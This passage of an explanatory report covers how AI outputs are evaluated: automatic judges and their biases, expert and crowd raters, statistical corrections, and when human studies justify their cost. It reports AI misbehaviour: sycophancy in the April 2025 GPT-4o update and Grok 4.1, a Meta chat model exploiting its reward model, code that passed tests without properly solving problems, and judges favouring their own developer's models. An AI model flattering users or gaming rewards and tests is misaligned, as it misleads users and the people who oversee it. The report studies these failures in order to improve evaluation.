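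A more direct test is to run the study again with new raters. Belz and colleagues recommend checking that a new evaluation method is reproducible before using it in a full study, and standardising methods so that researchers don't have to repeat the check every time. In the earlier example of 784 comparisons, a second run would add $784 in wages for short chat answers, but $62,720 and several more weeks for one-hour expert comparisons.

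## What automatic judges replace and what still needs people

A team can rerun an automatic judge within hours, usually at a small fraction of the price of a new human evaluation. Developers therefore use automatic judges for ongoing work, such as comparing models, supplying the reward signal during training and filtering machine-written training data (You et al.). Academic researchers seem to be doing the same, since a falling share of papers include a human evaluation. But an automatic judge only predicts what people would say, and its accuracy depends on the task, the model being tested and the people whose judgments it predicts.

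### How an automatic judge works

The simplest judge reads a fixed set of texts. For the reply about hard-boiled eggs, these might be the user's question, the reply, a food safety reference and an instruction to rate accuracy from 1 to 5. Most judges write a verdict, often with reasons, and a script extracts the score.

Narayanan instead ended the instructions with a request for a single digit and read off the probabilities the language model gave to the digits 1 to 5. These are available because a model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word. The score is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities, so if 4 had a probability of 60% and 5 had 40%, it would be 4.4. This gives finer scores than whole numbers and avoids the risk of a script extracting the wrong score from a written answer.

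A judge can also compare two outputs, but some of its errors then have little to do with quality. *Metric Match* mentions biases towards outputs in a certain position, longer outputs and outputs from the judge's own model. A team can detect position bias by judging each pair in both orders and disregarding any verdict that changes with the order. It can adjust for length statistically. A bias towards the judge's own model is harder to remove, because a replacement judge from another developer may favour that developer's models instead.

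A judge needs more than a fixed package of text when the decisive evidence is elsewhere, such as whether a program runs or what a drug's current prescribing information says. A survey by You and colleagues covers judges that work as agents and look for this evidence before deciding, as the *WebCompass* judge did when it clicked through websites. The survey compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly tested whether judges could predict preferences, a task that gives them less to look up.

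### Calibrating a judge

A team calibrates a judge on a random sample of human-labelled outputs. Where they disagree, the rubric may be ambiguous, and clearer wording may help both the judge and the raters. The team then needs a fresh sample for the final check, because instructions tuned on one sample may work well only on that sample.

Calibration can easily correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall. If the judge scores every output 10 points too high, the team can subtract 10. The same correction can't fix a judge that ranks outputs in the wrong order, because subtracting 10 from every score leaves the order unchanged.

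The team also has to decide whether the judge is good enough to use, and a small sample gives only a rough answer. Suppose the team requires a correlation of 0.7 with human scores. With 50 human labels, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.52 to 0.82. With 200 labels, the range is still 0.62 to 0.76. Choosing the sample with *Metric Match* reduced the average error in such estimates by 18.7% compared with a random sample. The method also beat random sampling about 65% of the time at determining whether a judge cleared a set threshold. That is useful, but it won't establish whether a borderline judge is good enough.

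### GDPval's experts and its automatic grader

GDPval is a good test of automatic judging because Patwardhan and colleagues compared an automatic judge with experts on long professional tasks. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request and a finished result, and many include reference files. At least three people reviewed every task. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks.

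For each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, experts from the relevant occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and gave written reasons. They also received the request and any reference files. An expert's first assessment of a task took 109 minutes on average. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% were catastrophic, for failures such as wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the experts rated GPT-5's version better. A win rate counts all of these cases as the same loss, though an employer would care a lot about the difference.

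OpenAI then trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make pairwise comparisons in the style of the experts. It agreed with an individual expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't judge reliably because it had no internet access, could run only Python code and processed sounds other than speech poorly.

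The grader did worse on the work of OpenAI's own more capable models. This may be partly because strong work is hard to tell from a professional's, which also makes experts disagree more. But on other companies' models, the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. They recommend grading by human experts and do not consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

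### What 71% and 66% mean

The grader may be further from expert level than a five-point gap makes it look, because the experts' own mistakes limit how often anyone can agree with them.

Suppose every comparison has a correct verdict and only two possible outcomes. Suppose also that all comparisons are equally difficult, and that each expert gets the verdict right with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

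p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, which gives p ≈ 0.82

If the grader is right with probability q, and its errors are independent of the experts' errors, then:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.66, which gives q ≈ 0.75

On these assumptions, an expert is right 82% of the time and the grader 75%, a gap of seven or eight points. A perfect grader would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, so 71% isn't the highest agreement a grader could reach. The gap is wider for a panel of experts, because a majority of three independent experts would be right 92% of the time, while running the grader three times would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

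The assumptions are only approximately true. Experts could declare a tie, and the agreement figures give half credit when one expert chose a tie and the other chose a winner. GDPval's results also contradict the assumption that all comparisons are equally difficult. If experts were wrong 18% of the time on every comparison, a model whose work was always worse would still win 18% of its comparisons. GPT-4o won only 12.5%, so experts must be more accurate when one piece of work is clearly worse.

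At the opposite extreme, 42% of comparisons could be so obvious that everyone gets them right, while the other 58% are matters of taste on which experts split evenly. Experts would then agree on 42% plus half of 58%, which is also 71%. No grader could then match individual experts more than 71% of the time, and 66% would be close to the maximum. The true maximum is probably between 71% and 82%, so the grader falls 5 to 16 points short of it.

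More comparisons can make up for random errors. Assuming equal difficulty, a model that should win 60% of its comparisons would win about 56.5% with expert raters and 54.9% with the grader, because errors pull both results towards 50%. Detecting the grader's smaller lead would take about 1.7 times as many comparisons as detecting the experts' lead. This is manageable if comparisons are cheap and there are enough different tasks.

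This may be why rankings of models can be trustworthy even when many individual verdicts are wrong. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons strongly agreed with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known answers. The result can't show that the same is true of tasks without known answers, which are the main reason for using judges. Extra comparisons also don't reduce a bias towards one developer's models, because every comparison has the same bias.

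### Who grades GDPval tasks now

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run many newer models on the 220 public tasks without expert raters. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an early version in which a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the work of two models; the current version uses a panel of judges. The company turns the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, so the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

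Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in November 2026 with a rating of 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The three are effectively tied, because a 10-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.4% and each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points.

This version uses neither the expert raters nor the professional's work. It sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600, so a rating shows how a model compares with other models but not whether its work is as good as a professional's. OpenAI still reports wins and ties, as in the original study, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the new model a score of 84.9%, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.4. Readers can't convert between these percentages and the ratings.

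AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it draws one judge for each pairwise comparison from a panel of three: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is meant to reduce bias towards models from the judge's own family. The panel spreads such biases across the test, but because only one judge decides each comparison, the others can't outvote its mistakes. Nor can the panel correct a preference that all three judges share, such as one for long documents. The company's test of video design has only one judge, Gemini 4 Argon, which is also one of the competitors.

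People still do much of the work behind these tests, but before any model produces an answer. Industry experts built the AA-Briefcase projects, and people wrote the reference answers for a test of data analysis. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. A team pays for a rubric once and can use it to score every later model, but the rubric won't cover problems that nobody thought to list.

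### Whose verdicts the judge predicts

Developers often report a judge's agreement with people as a single figure, as if it were fixed. Narayanan tested whether it is in November 2026, using the two panels from SummEval, whose average scores for the same 1,600 news summaries were almost unrelated.

The judges, six versions of the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Across the four qualities, the largest version's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' average. A developer could therefore describe the same judge as fairly good or useless, depending on whether it hired experts or crowd workers.

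The judge's average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 for its smallest version to 0.55 for its largest, but its correlation with crowd workers never exceeded 0.05. The three experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the largest judge did, so the judge's low correlation with the crowd wasn't due to lacking an ability that the experts had.

Narayanan also points out that a standard correction, which adjusts a judge's score for noise in the human ratings, can't detect this problem. Both panels' averages were reliable by the usual measures, so both would still pass as sound targets after the correction. A better check is whether the human scores distinguish between the systems at all. Differences between the 16 summarisation systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is roughly what chance would produce.

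The study covers one dataset and one family of judges, and it can't show why the panels differed. A gap this large may be unusual, but researchers can rarely check because few datasets include separate scores from two groups of raters on the same outputs.

### Consistent and wrong

Automatic judges are usually more consistent than people, but that isn't evidence that they are accurate. The script that searches for "7 days" would reject the correct reply about eggs every time.

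*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both properties. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced three answers to each of 100 questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small judge models scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
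| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score above the human average, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

A team that tested only for consistency would have chosen LLaMA-3-8B, which was worse on every other measure. Much of its error came from scoring answers too high, and subtracting 23 points from its scores would remove that part. Its correlation with human ratings would stay at 0.275, so its scores would still be weak evidence of which answers people thought were better.

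Both judges are small, old models, so these figures probably understate what leading models can do. The human raters also agreed unusually closely. The average correlation between pairs of the nine raters was 0.967, far higher than is normal for open-ended answers. But whatever the exact figures, running a judge again reveals only the errors that vary from run to run.

### Code that passed its tests

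Software tests are even more consistent than language models, and many people regard them as objective. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgment of the people who decide what goes into a project. It used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model proposes a code change, which passes if the automated tests succeed.

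METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know who had written each change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a main reason for any rejection.

Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50%.

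Even after adjusting for how maintainers treated human code, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- The change didn't properly solve the problem or contained bugs.
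- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of faults varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had more changes whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

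An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), found something similar. AI agents attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and often wrote working code that couldn't be used as it was because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

The 2026 result doesn't show that models are unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The review was somewhat artificial, since maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different today.

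The tests were much better at rejecting bad code than at identifying good code. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The sample is small, and the true rate of such errors could be close to 20%, but the result supports using tests to filter out failures and having people review the rest. In this study, the maintainers would not have had to review 210 of the 475 attempts.

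Developers of newer tests are trying to automate the maintainer's decision as well. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, combines software tests with a rubric and an automatic judge to assess whether a maintainer would accept a change. A good rubric could catch wordy code or a breach of the project's standards, but someone still has to compare the automatic grades with maintainers' decisions to find out whether it does.

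### Correcting automatic scores with a human sample

A team doesn't have to choose between cheap automatic scores and expensive human ones. It can have the judge score everything, have people check a random sample, and use the sample to correct the total:

Estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the checked outputs

Suppose an automatic judge passes 82% of 10,000 chatbot answers, and human raters check 200 of them at random. The judge passed 162 of these (81%), but the raters pass only 148 (74%). Subtracting this 7-point difference from the judge's overall 82% gives a corrected pass rate of 75%.

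The correction removes the judge's average bias, but the human sample still limits the precision of the result. Suppose the judge passed 22 answers that raters failed, and failed 8 that raters passed. Adding ten thousand automatic verdicts to the raters' 200 then reduces the standard error only slightly, from 3.1 points to 2.7.

The team can do a little better by giving the judge less weight:

Estimate = human average on the checked outputs + w × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the checked outputs)

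With w = 1, this is the same as the first formula. If H is the human score and J the judge's score, and automatic scores are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is proportional to:

Var(H) + w² Var(J) − 2w Cov(H, J)

The best weight is w = Cov(H, J) / Var(J), which reduces the variance to Var(H) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The human labels then give the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels would alone, which is 1.3 times as many at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 times as many at 0.9. In the example, the correlation is about 0.58 and the best weight is 0.65. The standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the 200 human labels give the same precision as about 300 would alone.

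The table applies this formula to several judges.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Small judges tested by Tiwari | 0.28 to 0.34 | 108 to 113 |
| GDPval's automatic grader | About 0.32 | About 111 |
| Largest judge tested by Narayanan, against experts | 0.43 to 0.61 | 123 to 158 |
| Best judge in *WebCompass* | 0.93 to 0.96 | 740 to 1,280 |

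The GDPval figure assumes that wins and losses are about equally common and ignores ties, in which case 66% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. A grader that seemed almost as good as an expert would therefore save OpenAI only about a tenth of its expert comparisons, if it wanted a win rate free of the grader's bias. Even a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert at most 82% of the time, which would make 100 expert verdicts worth about 170. The experts' own disagreements limit the saving. (The best model on TASTE matched human labels 60% of the time, which would make 100 labels worth about 104.)

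The *WebCompass* judge is far more useful because its scores closely follow human scores. Its checklists probably help by leaving less to personal taste.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang tried this approach in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), before language models were good enough to act as judges. They combined human ratings with automatic metrics for summaries and answers to questions, and cut costs by only 7% to 13%. By the formula above, savings of that size correspond to correlations of about 0.26 to 0.36.

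Newer work often uses the name prediction-powered inference for methods that correct automatic predictions with a small human sample and calculate a valid margin of error. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau et al., 2024) used GPT-4's verdicts this way and matched the precision of up to 50% more human labels. That is a clear improvement on 2018, but a team would still need at least two thirds as many human labels as it would without the automatic verdicts.

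In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that if a judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the tested model's answers, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a detailed checklist or a reference answer. They are hardest to achieve when the tested model is as capable as the best available judge and there is no such guide to what a good answer looks like.

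With very few human labels, reducing an estimate's variance may matter more than removing its bias. *Metric Match* gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate because an estimate can be right on average and still vary too much to be useful. This trade is reasonable for a quick decision about whether to keep developing a judge, but riskier for a published comparison between companies, where a small bias could favour one of them.

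Correcting an automatic judge with a sample of human verdicts works only for the kinds of outputs and raters in that sample. If a team corrects a GPT-based judge with human verdicts on Claude's answers and then applies the same correction to GPT's answers, any bias towards GPT will remain. A fair comparison needs human verdicts on both models' answers, so 400 labels split evenly provide only 200 per model.

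## Why human judging is concentrated at model launches

The value of a human study depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how damaging the wrong decision would be. The same study can therefore be a waste of money in the middle of development but well worth its price just before a launch.

### When a study is worth its cost

A developer should run a study if:

Chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the study + cost of the delay

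Suppose a study costs $60,000 and takes 14 days, and each day of waiting costs the developer $10,000 in lost sales and idle staff. The total cost is then $200,000. These figures are invented, and 14 days would be quick for a study with expert raters. The table applies the rule to two decisions.

| | Choosing between two checkpoints | Launching a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study changes the decision | 20% | 3% |
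| Loss avoided if it does | $5,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Expected benefit | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of study and delay | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The study is worthwhile only for the launch, even though it is much less likely to change that decision than the choice between checkpoints. A wrong choice of checkpoint matters little because the developer can go back to the other saved version, so even a study that was certain to change the choice would save only $5,000.

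The launch study breaks even if it has a 2% chance of changing the decision. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, and a developer who put it at 1% would skip the study. The rule is therefore more useful for ruling out studies of minor decisions than for settling close cases.

Delay accounts for $140,000 of the $200,000. If the developer can run the study alongside other launch preparations, the cost drops to $60,000 and the break-even chance to 0.6%. Launches often leave time for this. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, for example, OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its safeguards. But if a developer changes the model during that time, the raters may judge a version that the developer doesn't release.

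The chance of changing the decision has three parts:

Chance of a change = chance of a serious fault × chance that the study finds it × chance that the developer acts on it

Multiplying the invented values of 10%, 60% and 50% gives the 3% in the table. Only faults that cheaper tests would miss should count. If the developer will launch whatever the raters say, the last value is zero, and even an excellent study can't prevent a loss. Studies can also raise false alarms. If that happens 2% of the time and holding back a good model costs $1 million, the expected benefit falls by $20,000.

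### Which method suits which stage

Anthropic's guide for engineers recommends different methods for different stages of an agent's development.

| Method | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests | On every change to the agent and every model upgrade |
| Monitoring of real use | After launch |
| A/B tests | For significant changes, once there is enough traffic |
| User feedback | Constantly |
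| Reading records of what the agent did | On a sample every week |
| Structured human studies | To calibrate automatic judges, or when outputs are subjective |

This advice differs from the usual account because it reserves human studies for certain kinds of question rather than for launches. The guide is for teams that build agents. Some of these teams release changes every week and may have no single launch that matters as much to them as a new model does to an AI lab.

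The decision rule can justify a calibration study too, because one judge informs many decisions. Suppose calibration costs $6,000, the price of the 200 website verdicts in the earlier example, and doesn't delay development. If developers use the improved judge for 500 choices between checkpoints and avoid a $5,000 mistake in 2% of them, the study prevents $50,000 in losses.

Similar reasoning can lead teams to save even automatic tests for launches. In *AI Evals* (2026), a guide based on questions from thousands of engineers and product managers, Husain and Shankar discuss an expensive automatic judge that passes every output, so it provides little new information. If the failure it checks for would be moderately serious, they suggest running it about every two weeks or retiring it. If it checks whether an AI legal assistant reveals confidential information, they would run it before each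 release.

### Human raters before launch, live users afterwards

One team at Meta relied on human comparisons before its product launched and mostly replaced them with tests on live users afterwards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024.

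Raters compared two of these early versions by chatting with a character and choosing between two replies at every turn. The conversation then continued with a randomly chosen reply, regardless of the rater's preference, so that the history wouldn't favour either version. New versions won between 50.2% and 52.5% of comparisons with their predecessors.

Nie and colleagues describe this as consistent improvement, but the lower win rates are very close to a tie. By the formula in the section on cost, reliably detecting a true win rate of 52.5% takes about 3,100 independent comparisons, and detecting one of 50.2% takes about 490,000. The results against GPT-4o are better evidence of progress. The third version won 37.4% of those comparisons and the seventh won 46.2%.

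After the launch, the team A/B tested each new version, typically by giving it to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who had the current version. Seven of the eight versions increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much each active user used them. Each test took a week and measured the behaviour that Meta wanted to change, so there was less to learn from a paid panel.

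Only the side-by-side comparisons were concentrated before the launch, while other human work continued throughout. Annotators' preferences remained the main signal for training the model, and every version had to pass a red-teaming review, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

### Preference tests just before a release

xAI tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic before announcing it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company quietly gave early builds to a growing share of users between 1 and 14 November 2025 and ran blind pairwise comparisons. The new model won 64.78% of them against the previous one, and xAI released it to everyone on 17 November.

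The safety results published the same day, in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), were less encouraging. One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. For example, a user lists some of the elements in sodium bicarbonate, asks which is missing, and wrongly suggests nitrogen. Grok 4 agreed with such suggestions 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% when it reasoned before replying and 23% when it didn't.

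These results show that a model can clearly win a preference test while an important fault gets worse. A user who believes the answer is nitrogen may well prefer the reply that agrees. But the results don't prove that people preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic, since xAI had also changed the model's style and personality.

Launches also prompt human testing by outsiders. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, and the next day Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, published their places on its human preference leaderboard. The leaderboard included 54 models (Bhatia, 2026, *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*). Prolific already had a test and a pool of participants, so it could skip most of the usual preparation. Its results came too late to affect the release, but they could help customers choose a model.

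### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. It explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

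Before the launch, OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Automatic test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

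OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The expert testers were the only ones judging the model by a standard other than user feedback. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company's A/B tests also use these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings can make a model more flattering and raise its A/B scores at the same time.

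OpenAI's post says that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told the New York Times about a clearer warning. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave user data more weight than the testers' doubts.

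OpenAI then promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and A/B results are good.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Release checks will include tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

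Two later documents are consistent with these promises. The GPT-5 system card lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances, and in August 2026 OpenAI published safety evaluations for an update to GPT-5.6, which was already in ChatGPT. Neither shows whether testers' doubts have since stopped a launch, which would be a better test of the first promise.

### Testers need the power to stop a launch

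Under the decision rule, the work of OpenAI's testers prevented no loss, because they noticed the fault but the company didn't act on their warning. A bigger panel of testers might have made the warning harder to ignore, but it would have changed nothing if OpenAI had still given priority to the A/B results.

Still, the decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. If testers felt uneasy about five updates and only one turned out to be harmful, a developer that blocked all five would delay four good ones. OpenAI didn't say in its posts how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

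A developer can respond to a vague warning with a short, targeted study. For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, then written prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea or a wrong answer, and compared the old and new versions' responses. About 120 prompts per version would be enough to reliably detect a rise in sycophancy from 7% to 19%, like the one between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. At three minutes per judgment and $20 an hour, the 240 judgments would cost $240 in wages. The developer should also decide in advance how large a rise would stop the launch.

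The full rollback took OpenAI about 24 hours, but many of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had already talked to the sycophantic version. Withdrawing a model does not undo the effects of earlier conversations, so a launch can cause irreversible harm even if the developer can easily roll it back.

The decision rule also gives the wrong answer if a developer counts only its own losses, such as lost sales and bad publicity, because the developer then underestimates the harm a study could prevent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The cases can't all be blamed on an update that lasted a few days, and they don't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis.

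### The case against waiting for the launch

Human judging at the end of development comes when delay is most expensive and people are most eager to ship. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told OpenAI's staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. With a target like that, managers have to weigh testers' doubts against usage figures they badly want to improve.

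Late testing also makes faults harder to trace. The April update combined several changes, including the use of feedback, memory and newer data. A test of the final model can show that something is wrong without showing which change caused it. Earlier tests might not have solved the problem, because OpenAI had tested the changes individually and each had looked beneficial. The fault may have come from the combination.

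Fixing a fault found late can mean giving up improvements the developer wants to keep. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI restored a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as also sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

The final objection is that automatic scores can stop tracking human preferences during development. The twelfth version of Meta's character model had the best score yet from the team's reward model. On conversations sampled from real users, it won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version, while successful versions typically won 50% to 65%. Yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the A/B test.

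Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. The same version won only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations from internal testers, which was a warning sign. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as suspicious.

Reward models can also go out of date. One that Meta trained on human preferences collected up to September 2024 agreed with 61% of that month's preferences from interactive chats. It agreed with only 50% of the preferences from October and November, no better than guessing. A model trained on data up to December agreed with 67% of December's preferences. The team could measure the decline only because annotators kept producing new labels.

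### Small, regular samples

Developers can keep people involved throughout development without running a full study each time. According to Kumar M and colleagues, practical systems often combine continuous automatic scoring with periodic human checks. Husain and Shankar recommend that an expert who understands the users spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. They also suggest reading 10 to 20 records of real use each week, and at least 100 every two to four weeks.

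Half an hour of expert review easily passes the decision rule. At $120 an hour, it costs $60 and causes almost no delay. If a bad choice between checkpoints would cost $5,000, the review breaks even with a 1.2% chance of preventing it. Doing this every week would cost $3,120 a year, about 5% of the cost of the $60,000 study.

Regularly reading the records of test runs can also reveal mistakes in automatic scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the fixes and with a less restrictive setup for the agent. Anthropic's policy is not to take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some of the records.

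The chance that a small sample catches a fault depends mostly on how common the fault is. The table shows the chance that a random sample contains at least one example of the fault.

| Share of outputs with the fault | 20 outputs | 50 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | More than 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

A reviewer who reads a sample of 50 outputs will almost certainly find a fault that affects one in ten, provided they recognise it. Reviewers are more likely to find rarer faults if they pick unusually long conversations or ones that an automatic test has flagged. A sample chosen this way does not show how common a fault is, so Husain and Shankar advise including some random conversations in every batch.

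Similar models are still hard to tell apart with small samples. With 50 pairwise comparisons, a model has to win about 70% of the time for the difference to be reliably detectable.

Relying on one reviewer also has drawbacks. Husain and Shankar prefer a single expert for most small and medium-sized companies because it avoids conflicting standards. But someone who reads a product's outputs every week may get used to its faults, and usually knows which version produced the outputs. One person's judgments can also be too noisy to reveal progress. When Nie and colleagues checked two types of reward model against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, training raised accuracy from 59% to at most 61.5%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to between 71% and 73%. Those pairs were probably easier, but the comparison suggests a team should occasionally have several people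 judge the same outputs.

Reviewers' standards also change as they read, which Husain and Shankar call "criteria drift". This makes old and new scores harder to compare, but it lets reviewers notice problems that nobody had written into a rubric, as some of OpenAI's testers did.

Small random samples are also unlikely to reveal rare but serious harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to about 560,000 people. A random sample of 100 users would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. Developers therefore have to test deliberately how a model treats such users.

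## Human judgment in safety assessments

Some of the harms that developers test for are so severe that nobody can wait for evidence from live users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer has to judge before a launch whether a model could contribute to such harm, and much of the evidence comes from slow work by experts.

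### Why automatic tests are not enough

Random testing can't rule out very rare failures. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n random requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so after n clean results the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, testers would need three million clean results. At three minutes per judgment, that is 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person.

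An automatic judge could check three million answers. But if it wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand, people would have about 3,000 false alarms to review, and it might still miss a dangerous answer. Experts avoid this problem by choosing what to test. A biosecurity specialist knows which questions a dangerous person would get stuck on and can start with those. The possible loss is so large that even a small chance of finding a serious fault can justify paying for the specialist's time.

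Specialised work needs expert raters, as translation does. A fluent answer about a laboratory procedure may fail in practice for reasons that only someone who has done the work would notice.

The third problem is that an automatic test measures something easier to score than the real danger. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says these tests help developers decide whether a model is ready to deploy, and warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes two cases where the first reading of a result was misleading or incomplete.

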